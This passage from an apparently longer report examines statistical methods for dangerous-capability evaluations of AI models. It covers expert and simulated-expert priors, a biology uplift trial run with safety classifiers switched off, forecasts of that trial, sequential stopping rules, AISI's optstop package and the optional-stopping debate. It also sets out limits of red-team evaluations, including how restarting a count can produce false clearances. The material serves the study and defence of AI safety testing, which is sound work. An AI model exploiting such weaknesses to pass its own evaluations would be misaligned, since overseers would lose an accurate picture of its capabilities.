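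The method fixes some of the pilot's weaknesses. It says a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, which settles one of the questions that had divided the experts. Experts also practise estimating probabilities, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) probe their reasoning during the discussion. However, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

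To test the reviewing process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert and rewrote the reasons to match. The expert objected to all three. For example, the researchers raised the probability that attackers could run their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the expert replied that this was probably a little high and suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The test also shows only that the expert's beliefs were close to the researchers' own, and both could be wrong.

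Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also used a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and averaged their answers. The simulated experts gave higher estimates for harder tasks, as they should. When they judged the same models using two benchmarks, their estimates of the uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The estimates are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that they are accurate. In an earlier test, the simulated experts' answers resembled those of one of two groups of human experts, but nobody knew which group was right.

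Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask. Some participants wanted to find out whether simulated experts could replace people, while others distrusted such a new and largely unvalidated approach. Jackson and colleagues add that the approach would be circular, because a language model would be helping to judge the danger of systems built much like itself. This circularity would be especially awkward for a release decision, because a model that misjudges what models can do could introduce the same error into both the prior and the assessment the prior is supposed to inform.

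They also see the growing use of expert opinion as partly a way to make up for weak tests, with the risk that uncertainty only moves from the measurements into people's judgement. They consider it an unsolved problem to show that the estimates match reality. The catastrophes in the risk models haven't happened, so nobody can check the final figures against past cases. Smaller parts of the estimates can be checked, and they suggest using randomised trials to do so.

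SaferAI's method uses Beta distributions to estimate damage. These could in principle serve as priors, but the method does not update them with staged evaluation results. The researchers hope to register predictions before future trials comparing human hackers with and without AI. Another group had already collected forecasts of that kind in biology.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Those forecasts concerned the laboratory trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

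The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, so they had to work out which methods and materials they needed. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

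Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

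Hong and colleagues also report a risk ratio of 1.42, but this is a prediction of how much AI would multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It comes from a Bayesian model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. They fitted the model after the fact because so few people had finished. Its estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. The AI group had done better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded against 55%. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

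The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1, so modest help is more likely than none. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one could show little. People in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The AI models often supplied incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both findings might change as models improve and people learn to use them better.

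### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The median forecast across all 77 people was 27% for the group with AI and 12% for the group with only the internet. The table also includes the success rates that the trial's designers had assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

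| Who | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All of these forecasts were too high for both study groups, especially the group with AI. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, so the error may have little to do with AI.

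The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which is surprising because they know the work best. But their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, almost exactly the pooled model's later estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The ratio of two medians is a rough guide to what individuals believed, but it suggests that the virologists mainly overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. A developer that wants a prior on uplift could ask specialists how much AI would improve the success rate and use a pilot study to estimate the rate without AI.

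This trial also doesn't settle whether forecasters are better than specialists. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the ranking stayed the same in more than three quarters of the random resamples of Parry and colleagues' data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found forecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. That comparison covers far more questions, but most of them did not concern novices in a laboratory.

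The designers assumed that 18.8% of one group and 40.4% of the other would succeed, in which case about 75 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference nine times out of ten. With the success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The designers gave their assumption no weight when they analysed the results, but it still weakened the evidence because they had used it to set the size of the trial.

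Recruiting more people would have been expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, though most of the costs were fixed, according to one organiser's reflections published by METR. It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the results of cheaper tests, and would accept the delay only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

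### When experts underestimated the models

A few months before these forecasts, experts had been badly wrong in the other direction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Among other questions, they asked when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the SecureBio virology troubleshooting test described earlier.

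The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The experts had expected most of the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

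The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. Anyone who used the 0.3% figure because that result seemed years away was therefore using an estimate the experts would have multiplied by five.

The two errors are compatible. Experts in the survey underestimated how well a model would answer written questions, while experts forecasting the trial overestimated how much a model would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. The second group may have overreacted to the kind of progress the first had failed to foresee, since by the summer of 2025 models were beating specialists on many biology benchmarks. Whatever the reason, there is no simple correction, because raising every expert estimate after the survey would have made the trial forecasts worse.

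Underestimating the model is the worse mistake in a release decision, because it can lead to a false clearance. The panel prior in the running example is reassuring, and it concerns a model working alone on a computer task. That task is much closer to the virology test, where the experts underestimated what AI could do, than to the laboratory trial. A panel that has predicted human trials well might still predict this kind of task poorly.

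### How much weight a forecast deserves

How much a wrong forecast matters depends on the number of observations it counts for. In the trial, an analyst could have used the median forecast of 27% as a prior for the success rate of the group with AI. If the prior has average p and is worth m participants, and k of n real participants succeed, the average of the posterior is:

(m × p + k) / (m + n)

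If the forecast is given the weight of 10 participants, the prior is Beta(2.7, 7.3). After 4 successes in 77, the posterior average is 6.7/87, or 7.7%, not far from the observed 5.2%. With a weight of 100, the prior is Beta(27, 73) and the posterior average is 31/177, or 17.5%. The analyst would then report more than three times the observed success rate, because over half of the information comes from the forecast.

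The same calculation for the other forecasts gives these posterior averages:

| Prior for the group with AI | Worth 10 participants | Worth 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 16% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| All forecasters, 27% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Virologists, 40% | 9.2% | 24.9% |

The least accurate group at the low weight comes closer to the result than the most accurate group at the high weight. In this case, giving the forecast a low weight mattered more than choosing the right forecasters.

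One way to check a proposed weight is to compare it with past forecast errors. A prior centred on 27% and worth 100 participants has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The forecast missed by about 22 points, or five standard deviations, which should almost never happen if the prior is well calibrated. At a weight of 10, the standard deviation is 13 points, and a miss that large would not be unusual. One trial can't determine the right weight for the next panel, but anyone who proposes 100 ought to explain why the next panel should do so much better than the last.

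To set the prior's weight, an analyst needs each expert's own range, not just a measure of how closely the experts agree. This is why the protocol asks for a lowest and a highest value before it asks for a best guess. After learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 of the forecasters predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. A Beta distribution that narrow would carry as much weight as roughly 500 participants. The original group had only 77 people, and their results alone are compatible with true success rates from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters had converged on a best guess, but most of them may have been quite unsure of it.

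## Rules for ending a test early

After weighting its prior, a developer still has to decide when to stop testing. The running example has so far used one rule, which clears the model once the probability that θ exceeds 5% drops below 5%. Statisticians have devised several others, mostly for drug trials and factory inspection. Some depend on how probable a claim has become, and some on how the full test is likely to turn out. Others compare two possible success rates or depend only on how precise the estimate is. With the same panel prior, a run of failures can end the test after 20 attempts under one rule and after more than 300 under another.

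Stopping rules from drug trials need some adaptation for capability tests. Many of them end a trial for futility, when the drug seems unlikely to work well enough to justify treating more patients. In a capability test, a futility stop means that the model seems unlikely to have the dangerous ability, so it is cleared. The arithmetic is the same, but stopping too early may lead to the release of a dangerous model rather than the loss of a useful treatment.

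### Posterior-probability rules

Drug trials make wide use of rules like the one in the running example. After k successes in n attempts, with a prior Beta(a,b), the developer clears the model when

1 − F(0.05; a+k, b+n−k) < c

Here F is the cumulative Beta distribution, so the left side is the posterior probability that θ exceeds 5%. The developer sets the level c in advance, ideally based on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* (Sambucini, 2021) describes a version by the statisticians Thall and Simon that repeats the calculation as patients' results arrive, until the trial stops early or reaches its maximum size.

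Only the counts matter, so testers can work out the whole rule before the test begins. With c = 5%, the running example gives these figures:

| Successes so far | Attempts needed to clear, panel prior | Attempts needed to clear, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 58 |
| 1 | 54 | 92 |
| 2 | 85 | 123 |
| 3 | 114 | 152 |

With such a table, nobody has to calculate anything during the test, and it is harder to bend the rule after a disappointing result.

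Investigators have ended trials this way. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes three linked trials of heparin, a blood thinner, in critically ill Covid-19 patients. The investigators would consider stopping once there was at least a 95% probability that the odds ratio was below 1.2, which would mean heparin had at most a small benefit. The results reached that threshold, and the trials stopped early.

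If the prior matches reality, the rule guarantees that no more than 5% of the models the developer clears will be above the threshold. But it does not limit how often the developer clears a model exactly at the threshold, which is why, under the panel prior, the chance of that mistake could be 36%.

The rule also works badly for raising an alarm. Suppose the developer raises one when the probability that θ exceeds 5% goes above 95%. The flat prior starts at 95%, so a single success in the first six attempts is enough. Under the panel prior, even four successes in four attempts give only 93.8%, so the test continues. No sensible developer would consider the question unresolved after the model had broken into the practice network every time. The alarm threshold therefore needs separate consideration, and so does a prior that can outweigh four straight successes.

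Statisticians usually check a rule by simulation before they use it. Lee (2024), in *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, distinguishes two priors in this process. Statisticians draw the true success rates for simulated trials from a "sampling prior" and analyse the results with a "fitting prior". A developer could simulate thousands of tests of a model with θ fixed at 5%, analyse each with the panel prior, and count the false clearances. It could then adjust c until the count was acceptable.

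After this adjustment, c may no longer look like a natural level of doubt. In one of Sambucini's examples, a trial of up to 40 patients compares a new drug with a standard treatment that works for about 40% of them. To limit the chance of passing a drug that is no better to 10%, the trial has to stop whenever the probability of a meaningful improvement is 27.8% or lower. The 27.8% comes from the desired error rate, not from a judgment about how much doubt should end a trial.

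### Predicting how the test will end

A posterior probability describes the evidence so far. A predictive probability is the chance that the test will reach its goal if it runs to its planned end. Suppose the developer plans N attempts and has seen k successes in n. For each possible number of later successes y, it calculates the probability of y and checks whether the final result would clear the model:

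PP = sum over y of P(y | k, n) × I(k+y successes in N attempts would clear the model)

I equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of y come from the posterior, so they account for uncertainty about θ. When the posterior is Beta(1,b), the chance of m more failures in a row is b/(b+m).

After 10 failures in the running example, the panel prior has become Beta(1,49). The developer needs 10 more failures to clear the model without a success, and the chance of getting them is 49/59, or 83%. Under the flat prior, which has become Beta(1,11), the developer needs 48 more failures, and the chance of getting them is 11/59, or 19%.

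The forecast's accuracy depends on the prior. If θ is really 5%, the chance of ten more failures is 60%, compared with 83% under the panel prior.

Predictive probabilities are most useful for abandoning a test that can no longer clear the model. Suppose the developer uses the flat prior and can run at most 100 attempts. With two successes, it would need 123 attempts to clear the model, so a second success makes clearance impossible and further attempts under this plan pointless. If that success comes on the 60th attempt, the probability that θ exceeds 5% is only 41%, so the result doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. The developer needs a plan for this outcome, such as a larger test or extra safeguards.

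Some trials use predictive probabilities to stop for futility and posterior probabilities to declare success. *ACTIV-6*, a trial of existing medicines for Covid-19, planned interim analyses at 300, 600 and 900 participants. Its guidelines were to stop for futility if the chance of showing a benefit at 1,200 participants was below 5%, and to declare success if the posterior probability of benefit was above 95%. *The WIRE study* takes the same approach with groups of up to 12 patients. It closes a group early for success if the probability that more than 20% respond is above 98%, and for futility if the chance of a promising final result is below 2%.

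This division makes sense for capability tests too. Predicting the outcome is a reasonable way to decide whether more attempts are worth the money. But if a developer cleared a model because the full test would probably have cleared it, the developer would be relying on attempts it never ran.

*Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* points out a practical advantage of using the predictive probability. The same predictive level can serve at every look, because the calculation already allows for the data still to come. Testers still have to find a suitable level by simulation. For complicated tests with no simple formula, *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* (Hagar, Golchi and Klein, 2025) describes how to simulate the predictive probability itself. The analyst draws a success rate from the current posterior, generates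 the remaining results, and checks whether the completed test would succeed. After many repetitions, the share that succeed estimates the probability.

### Stricter limits at early looks

Results from human trials often arrive in batches, which suits analysis at a few planned points, called looks. A group-sequential design sets a separate limit for each look. At look t, the developer clears the model only if the probability that θ exceeds 5% is below the limit c_t. The limits can start very strict and relax as results accumulate, because a lucky run is more likely to mislead when there are few results.

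These designs began outside Bayesian statistics. Pocock's limits, from 1977, are equally strict at every look at the data. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, are very strict at first and close to those of an ordinary test by the end. Statisticians dispute whether repeated looks raise the risk of error in a Bayesian test, but a developer can use stricter early limits either way.

A Bayesian design known as BOP2 calculates the limit from the share of the planned sample that has arrived:

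C(n) = λ × (n/N)^γ

Sambucini adapts this to the 40-patient trial and finds by simulation that λ = 0.38 and γ = 0.95 work best. After 10 patients, the trial stops for futility only if the probability of a meaningful improvement is about 10% or lower. The limit rises to 38% after 40 patients. The earlier design used a limit of 27.8% throughout, so it was more likely to abandon a good drug because a few early patients did badly by chance.

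In the running example, suppose a developer with the panel prior looks at the results after 20, 40 and 60 attempts. It could require a probability below 5% every time, or below 1%, 2.5% and 5% in turn. The stricter figures are only an illustration, but the consequences are easy to calculate:

| | 5% at every look | 1%, then 2.5%, then 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clears after 20 attempts | With no successes | Never |
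| Clears after 40 attempts | With no successes | With no successes |
| Clears after 60 attempts | With at most one success | With at most one success |
| Chance of clearing a model with θ = 5% | 41% | 23% |
| Chance of clearing a model with θ = 1% | 93% | 89% |
| Average attempts when θ = 1% | 27 | 47 |

The stricter limits almost halve the chance of a false clearance, to 23%, and barely change how often the safer model passes. They require about 20 more attempts on average. A 23% chance is still a poor result for a test of a dangerous capability, and stricter limits delay a clearance without reducing the weight of the panel prior.

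The developer also has to choose the number and timing of the looks in advance, which can take a lot of computing because statisticians normally simulate each candidate design at many sample sizes. Hagar and colleagues show how to estimate the error rates over a range of sample sizes from simulations at only two, which would make it easier for a test team to compare designs.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

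In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control that needs no prior. The tester names two success rates, one dangerous and one acceptable, and keeps track of how well each explains the results. With rates of 5% and 1%, the likelihood ratio after k successes and f failures is

Λ = (0.05/0.01)^k × (0.95/0.99)^f

The tester chooses a false alarm rate α and a false clearance rate β. Testing stops with a clearance when Λ falls to β/(1−α) and with an alarm when it rises to (1−β)/α. If both error rates are 5%, these limits are 1/19 and 19.

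A failure is only slightly more likely at a 1% success rate than at 5%, so each one lowers the ratio by about 4%. A model is cleared if it fails its first 72 attempts. One success multiplies the ratio by five, which takes about 39 failures to undo, so a model with a single success needs 112 attempts to be cleared. Two successes in the first eight attempts end the test with an alarm.

However long the test runs, the chance that it clears a model with a success rate of 5% or more is at most 1 in 19. If the true rate is one of the two that the tester named, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average.

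*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, applies Wald's test to claims that a model lacks a capability. They report that when the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test of fixed size. The reduction is similar in the running example, where a fixed test with the same two error rates takes 181 attempts and clears a model with no more than four successes. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 107 attempts on average if θ is 1%.

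Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also examine published evaluations and find that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the claim that a capability was absent. Testing for many capabilities makes the problem worse, because each test adds another chance of wrongly concluding that a capability is absent. They offer two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. In a test with a fixed number of trials, 59 straight failures rule out a 5% success rate with 5% error. For ten capabilities, each test would have to meet an error rate of 0.5%, which takes 104 straight failures.

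Wald's test has no prior, but the choice of an acceptable rate matters almost as much. The closer it is to the dangerous rate, the longer it takes to tell them apart:

| Acceptable rate, compared with 5% | Straight failures needed to clear |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 |
| 1% | 72 |
| 2.5% | 114 |
| 4% | 282 |

A developer who names 0% as the lower rate can finish quickly, but a single success triggers an alarm because it would be impossible at that rate. If the true rate lies between the two named rates, the test can take many attempts. With named rates of 5% and 1%, the ratio doesn't tend to rise or fall if θ is about 2.5%, which is the panel's best guess. The developer would need to set a maximum number of attempts and decide what to do if the test reaches it.

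The calculation can still include expert opinion, because the odds of the 5% rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ. Suppose the panel gave a 13.5% chance to the 5% rate and the rest to the 1% rate. Then 27 straight failures, instead of 72, would reduce the probability of the dangerous rate to below 5%. As before, the test is shorter only because of the panel's opinion.

Statisticians have since extended Wald's idea. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the newer e-values as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the claim under test is true. Someone betting against a success rate of 5% might gain about 4% of their money after every failure and lose 80% of it after every success. Large winnings are evidence that the rate is below 5%, no matter when the bettor stops. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach to calculate intervals for a language model's average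 error that remain valid even when testers use them to decide when to stop.

### How far a run of failures goes

All of these rules need many more failures when the dangerous success rate is very low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many for tests that count harmful outputs. To favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten, a test needs 458 prompts without a harmful output. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, 520 such prompts are only weak evidence, multiplying the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and a factor of ten would take about 4,600. Kaur works at a security company, APIsec, but anyone can check the arithmetic. For rare behaviours, even a 40% shorter test may be far too long to run.

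A model may almost never complete a task with several steps, so testers sometimes start it from a prepared position at each step and let it make a few attempts from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what testers can conclude if every attempt fails. In one example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, and testers want to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

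The answer depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure in real use. If each failure sends it back to the start, the 40 failures support the claim for an attacker who makes up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, they support the claim for only up to 10 attempts. Before deciding that 40 failures are enough, testers therefore need to know whether an attacker could save a half-finished intrusion. The result also assumes that the model is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test.

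Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule chosen or changed after seeing the results needs its own error calculation. Suppose the developer in the running example plans to clear the model after 59 straight failures. If θ is 5%, the chance of a false clearance is 4.8%. But if the developer restarts the count once, after the first success, that chance rises to 9.5%. The developer could easily defend the restart as a sensible response to a fluke.

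### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Language model evaluations often repeat every question the same number of times, even when some answers are already clear. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released optstop, a free software package, to reduce this waste. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method.

The package calculates an interval that should contain the success rate with a chosen probability, 97% by default. If its ends are θ_L and θ_U, testing stops when

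θ_U − θ_L < δ

In the main experiment, δ was 0.05, or five percentage points. Testing can also stop if the interval has almost stopped narrowing. The package applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one question and to a group of questions. For a group, it uses a statistical model that lets the questions differ in difficulty while sharing information between them.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials. The software ran all of them but recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from the shortened test differed from the full test's score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

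These are large savings with little loss of accuracy, but the tests used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and writing. None measured a dangerous capability, and stopping early would save less in tests with fewer repetitions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the package on finished evaluations first, then running it alongside a full test, and only then letting it stop tests. AISI says it is still exploring how to use the package.

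#### The safeguard for rare successes

A precision rule is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds. A string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, so the test can end before the rare success that testers may be looking for. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. In a simplified version of the running example, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed to stop the test from 68 to 348 with the flat prior and from 30 to 310 with the panel prior.

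The nine settings did not test this safeguard because even the model with the lowest pass rate succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated results with a success rate of about 1% (0.65% in the sample). Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, testing continued for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 used most of the 2,000 trials and added little accuracy.

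However, the safeguard in this experiment applied to estimates below 10%, while the released package applies it by default only below 1%. If the package checks the same kind of estimate, a value of 2.7% after 120 trials would not have triggered its default safeguard. The experiment shows that more caution helps when successes are rare, but not that the default setting would have added that caution in time.

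#### A narrow interval can be in the wrong place

Pilditch also simulated results with known success rates to see how often the intervals contained the true rate. Nominal 94% intervals did so only about 80% of the time. The simulation used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall. When the true rate was exactly zero, the intervals never contained it, partly because the statistical model does not allow any question's rate to fall below 0.25%. Pilditch says that optstop controls the width of an interval but does not guarantee how often it contains the true rate. A developer should not treat one of its 97% intervals as 97% assurance that a model is below a threshold.

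The prior also affects when a test ends. By default, optstop places about 95% of its weight on success rates between 5% and 95%, which is an odd starting point for an ability that a model may barely have. Testers can instead centre the prior on an earlier result, which can end the test sooner. Pilditch expects 10 to 20 questions to correct a badly chosen prior when performance is moderate, but gives no such figure for very low success rates.

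#### Why precision does not settle the decision

Suppose the model in the running example succeeds 20 times in 400 attempts. With a flat prior, the 97% interval runs from about 3% to about 8%, which is narrow enough to stop the test. But the probability that θ exceeds the 5% threshold is about 55%, so the developer still doesn't know which side of the threshold the model is on.

A precision rule can also prolong a test unnecessarily. If the model succeeds in five of its first ten attempts, the interval runs from roughly 20% to 80%, which is too wide for the rule to end the test. But the success rate is almost certainly above 5%, and more attempts would only show by how much.

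Pilditch distinguishes precision rules, which are meant for describing how well a model performs, from rules for choosing between hypotheses. A developer with a threshold needs the second kind. The developer could stop as soon as the interval excludes 5%, but that would be another posterior-probability rule, with the same dependence on the prior.

### Choosing which prompt to test next

A test usually contains many tasks, and some settle sooner than others. Kher and colleagues use the results so far to decide where the next attempt should go. Their main method tries to find out how many prompts have a success rate above some level ν. For prompt m, let γ_m be the current probability that its rate is at or below ν. The uncertainty about that prompt is γ_m(1−γ_m), which is largest when the two possibilities are equally likely. If the next attempt would change γ_m to γ_m,1 after a success or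 γ_m,0 after a failure, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

γ_m(1−γ_m) − [θ_m γ_m,1(1−γ_m,1) + (1−θ_m) γ_m,0(1−γ_m,0)]

The next attempt goes to the prompt with the largest value. Because θ_m is unknown, the "greedy" version uses its current average. Thompson sampling instead draws a random value from the posterior, which makes the choice less predictable.

With the flat prior and 5% threshold of the running example, a task with 20 straight failures has a 34% probability of exceeding the threshold, while a task with 58 has a probability under 5%. By this formula, the next attempt is worth about 18 times as much on the first task. A third task with three successes in ten attempts would receive almost no further testing because it is already very likely to be above 5%.

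Kher and colleagues compared this with giving every prompt the same number of attempts. The greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts on two benchmarks where models carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation or answer questions by searching the web. It needed fewer than half as many on a benchmark that compares the answers of two models. On JailbreakBench, the set of 100 harmful requests mentioned earlier, it had no significant advantage.

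That exception matters for dangerous capabilities. The goal there was to count the requests that the model refused more than 95% of the time. Nearly all of them were close to or above that level, so there were few clear cases to take attempts from. A refusal rate above 95% is a compliance rate below 5%, so a capability test with a 5% threshold could have the same problem when the model nearly always fails. When Kher and colleagues lowered the refusal level to 80% or less, most requests soon passed it and the method saved 54% to 84% of the attempts. But a developer can't change the threshold just to reduce the number of attempts.

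The method also targets the number of tasks above a threshold, while a developer may care most about the single task that the model does best. It would give few further attempts to a task with 58 straight failures, even if a rare success there would be far more serious than success elsewhere. The method only distributes attempts, so the developer still needs a budget or one of the other rules to decide when to stop.

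## Whether repeated looks at the data distort the conclusion

Most of these rules let a developer check the results after every attempt and stop as soon as they are good enough, which statisticians call optional stopping. In ordinary significance testing, optional stopping makes false findings more common, so researchers who want to look early have to meet a stricter standard. Many Bayesians think their method needs no such correction. The dispute goes back to the 1940s, and neither side has made a mathematical mistake. They disagree about whether to ask what a particular set of results supports or how often a rule goes wrong.

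### Why the reason for stopping drops out

Suppose two teams test the same model in the running example, and each records 58 failures and no successes. One team had planned exactly 58 attempts. The other checked the results after every attempt and would have continued if it had seen a success. With the flat prior, both teams calculate a 4.8% probability that θ exceeds 5%.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows why the teams' stopping plans make no difference. The probability of the results given θ is (1−θ)^58 multiplied by the probability that the team stops at that point given those results. The second factor is 1 for both teams whatever θ is, so it does not affect the posterior.

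Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *Consequences and Criticisms of the LP and RLP*, call this the Stopping Rule Principle and trace it to the statistician George Barnard, who didn't want an experimenter's private intentions to affect the conclusion. In their example, a scientist's 100 observations just pass the usual test of significance. A careful statistician asks what the scientist would have done if they hadn't passed, and the scientist says he would have collected another 100. That plan makes the standard stricter, so the same result no longer counts as significant. After further questions, the verdict depends on whether the scientist's grant would have been renewed.

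The principle holds only if the reason for stopping contains no information about θ that is missing from the recorded results. If a team stops because an engineer saw the model break into the network during an unrecorded run, the analysis should include that run. A developer who restarts the count after a success is also discarding data, which is as serious an error in a Bayesian analysis as in any other.

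The statistician Donald Berry later defended the stopping rule principle, writing that "there is no penalty for continual data analysis". In *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019) point out that a detective never adjusts the evidence in a murder case for when the investigation might have ended. Pilditch cites the principle as a key justification for the Bayesian approach in optstop, AISI's package for ending evaluations early.

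### A model exactly at the threshold

The critics judge a method by how often it leads to errors. In a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but saw this as a point against them. He argued that if someone deliberately continues until the results look right, anyone who doesn't know this will be misled. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, still defends this view. It defines the relevant error rate as the probability of reaching a "significant" result at any point up to the end of the trial.

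The running example shows how that probability grows. Suppose θ is exactly 5%, which counts as dangerous, and the developer uses the flat prior and looks after every attempt. The first chance to clear the model comes after 58 straight failures:

0.95^58 = 5.1%

If the model has succeeded once by then, the next chance comes at 92 attempts, provided there are no further successes. The single success can fall on any of the first 58 attempts, and the other 91 attempts must fail:

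58 × 0.05 × 0.95^91 = 2.7%

The chance of a false clearance is now 7.8%. A developer who looked only once, after 92 attempts, would clear the same model 5.2% of the time. The table continues the calculation and adds a model with twice the threshold success rate.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Cleared by then if θ = 5% | Cleared by then if θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 5.1% | 0.22% |
| 92 | 1 | 7.8% | 0.26% |
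| 123 | 2 | 9.7% | 0.27% |
| 152 | 3 | 11.0% | 0.28% |
| 180 | 4 | 12.2% | 0.28% |

With unlimited attempts, the middle column approaches 100%. When θ is exactly 5%, the posterior probability that it exceeds 5% keeps fluctuating and eventually falls below any level the developer has chosen. Wagenmakers and colleagues concede that this happens when a test checks only which side of a boundary the true value is on, as a capability threshold test does, and the true value is exactly on the boundary.

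Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, found similar growth in false positives in a simple drug trial with up to 1,000 patients. The trial counts as a success if the probability that the drug works exceeds 95% at any look at the data. For a drug with no effect, this happens 5% of the time with one look, 17% with ten and 39% with a thousand.

At θ = 10%, however, repeated looks barely matter. The evidence against the model accumulates too fast for a lucky run to outweigh it, and the chance of a false clearance stays below 0.3% however long the test continues. Repeated looks add errors mostly for models very close to the threshold, where a mistake matters least. A model that succeeds 5.1% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds 4.9% of the time, though a developer's policy treats them differently.

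### The sense in which the Bayesian is right

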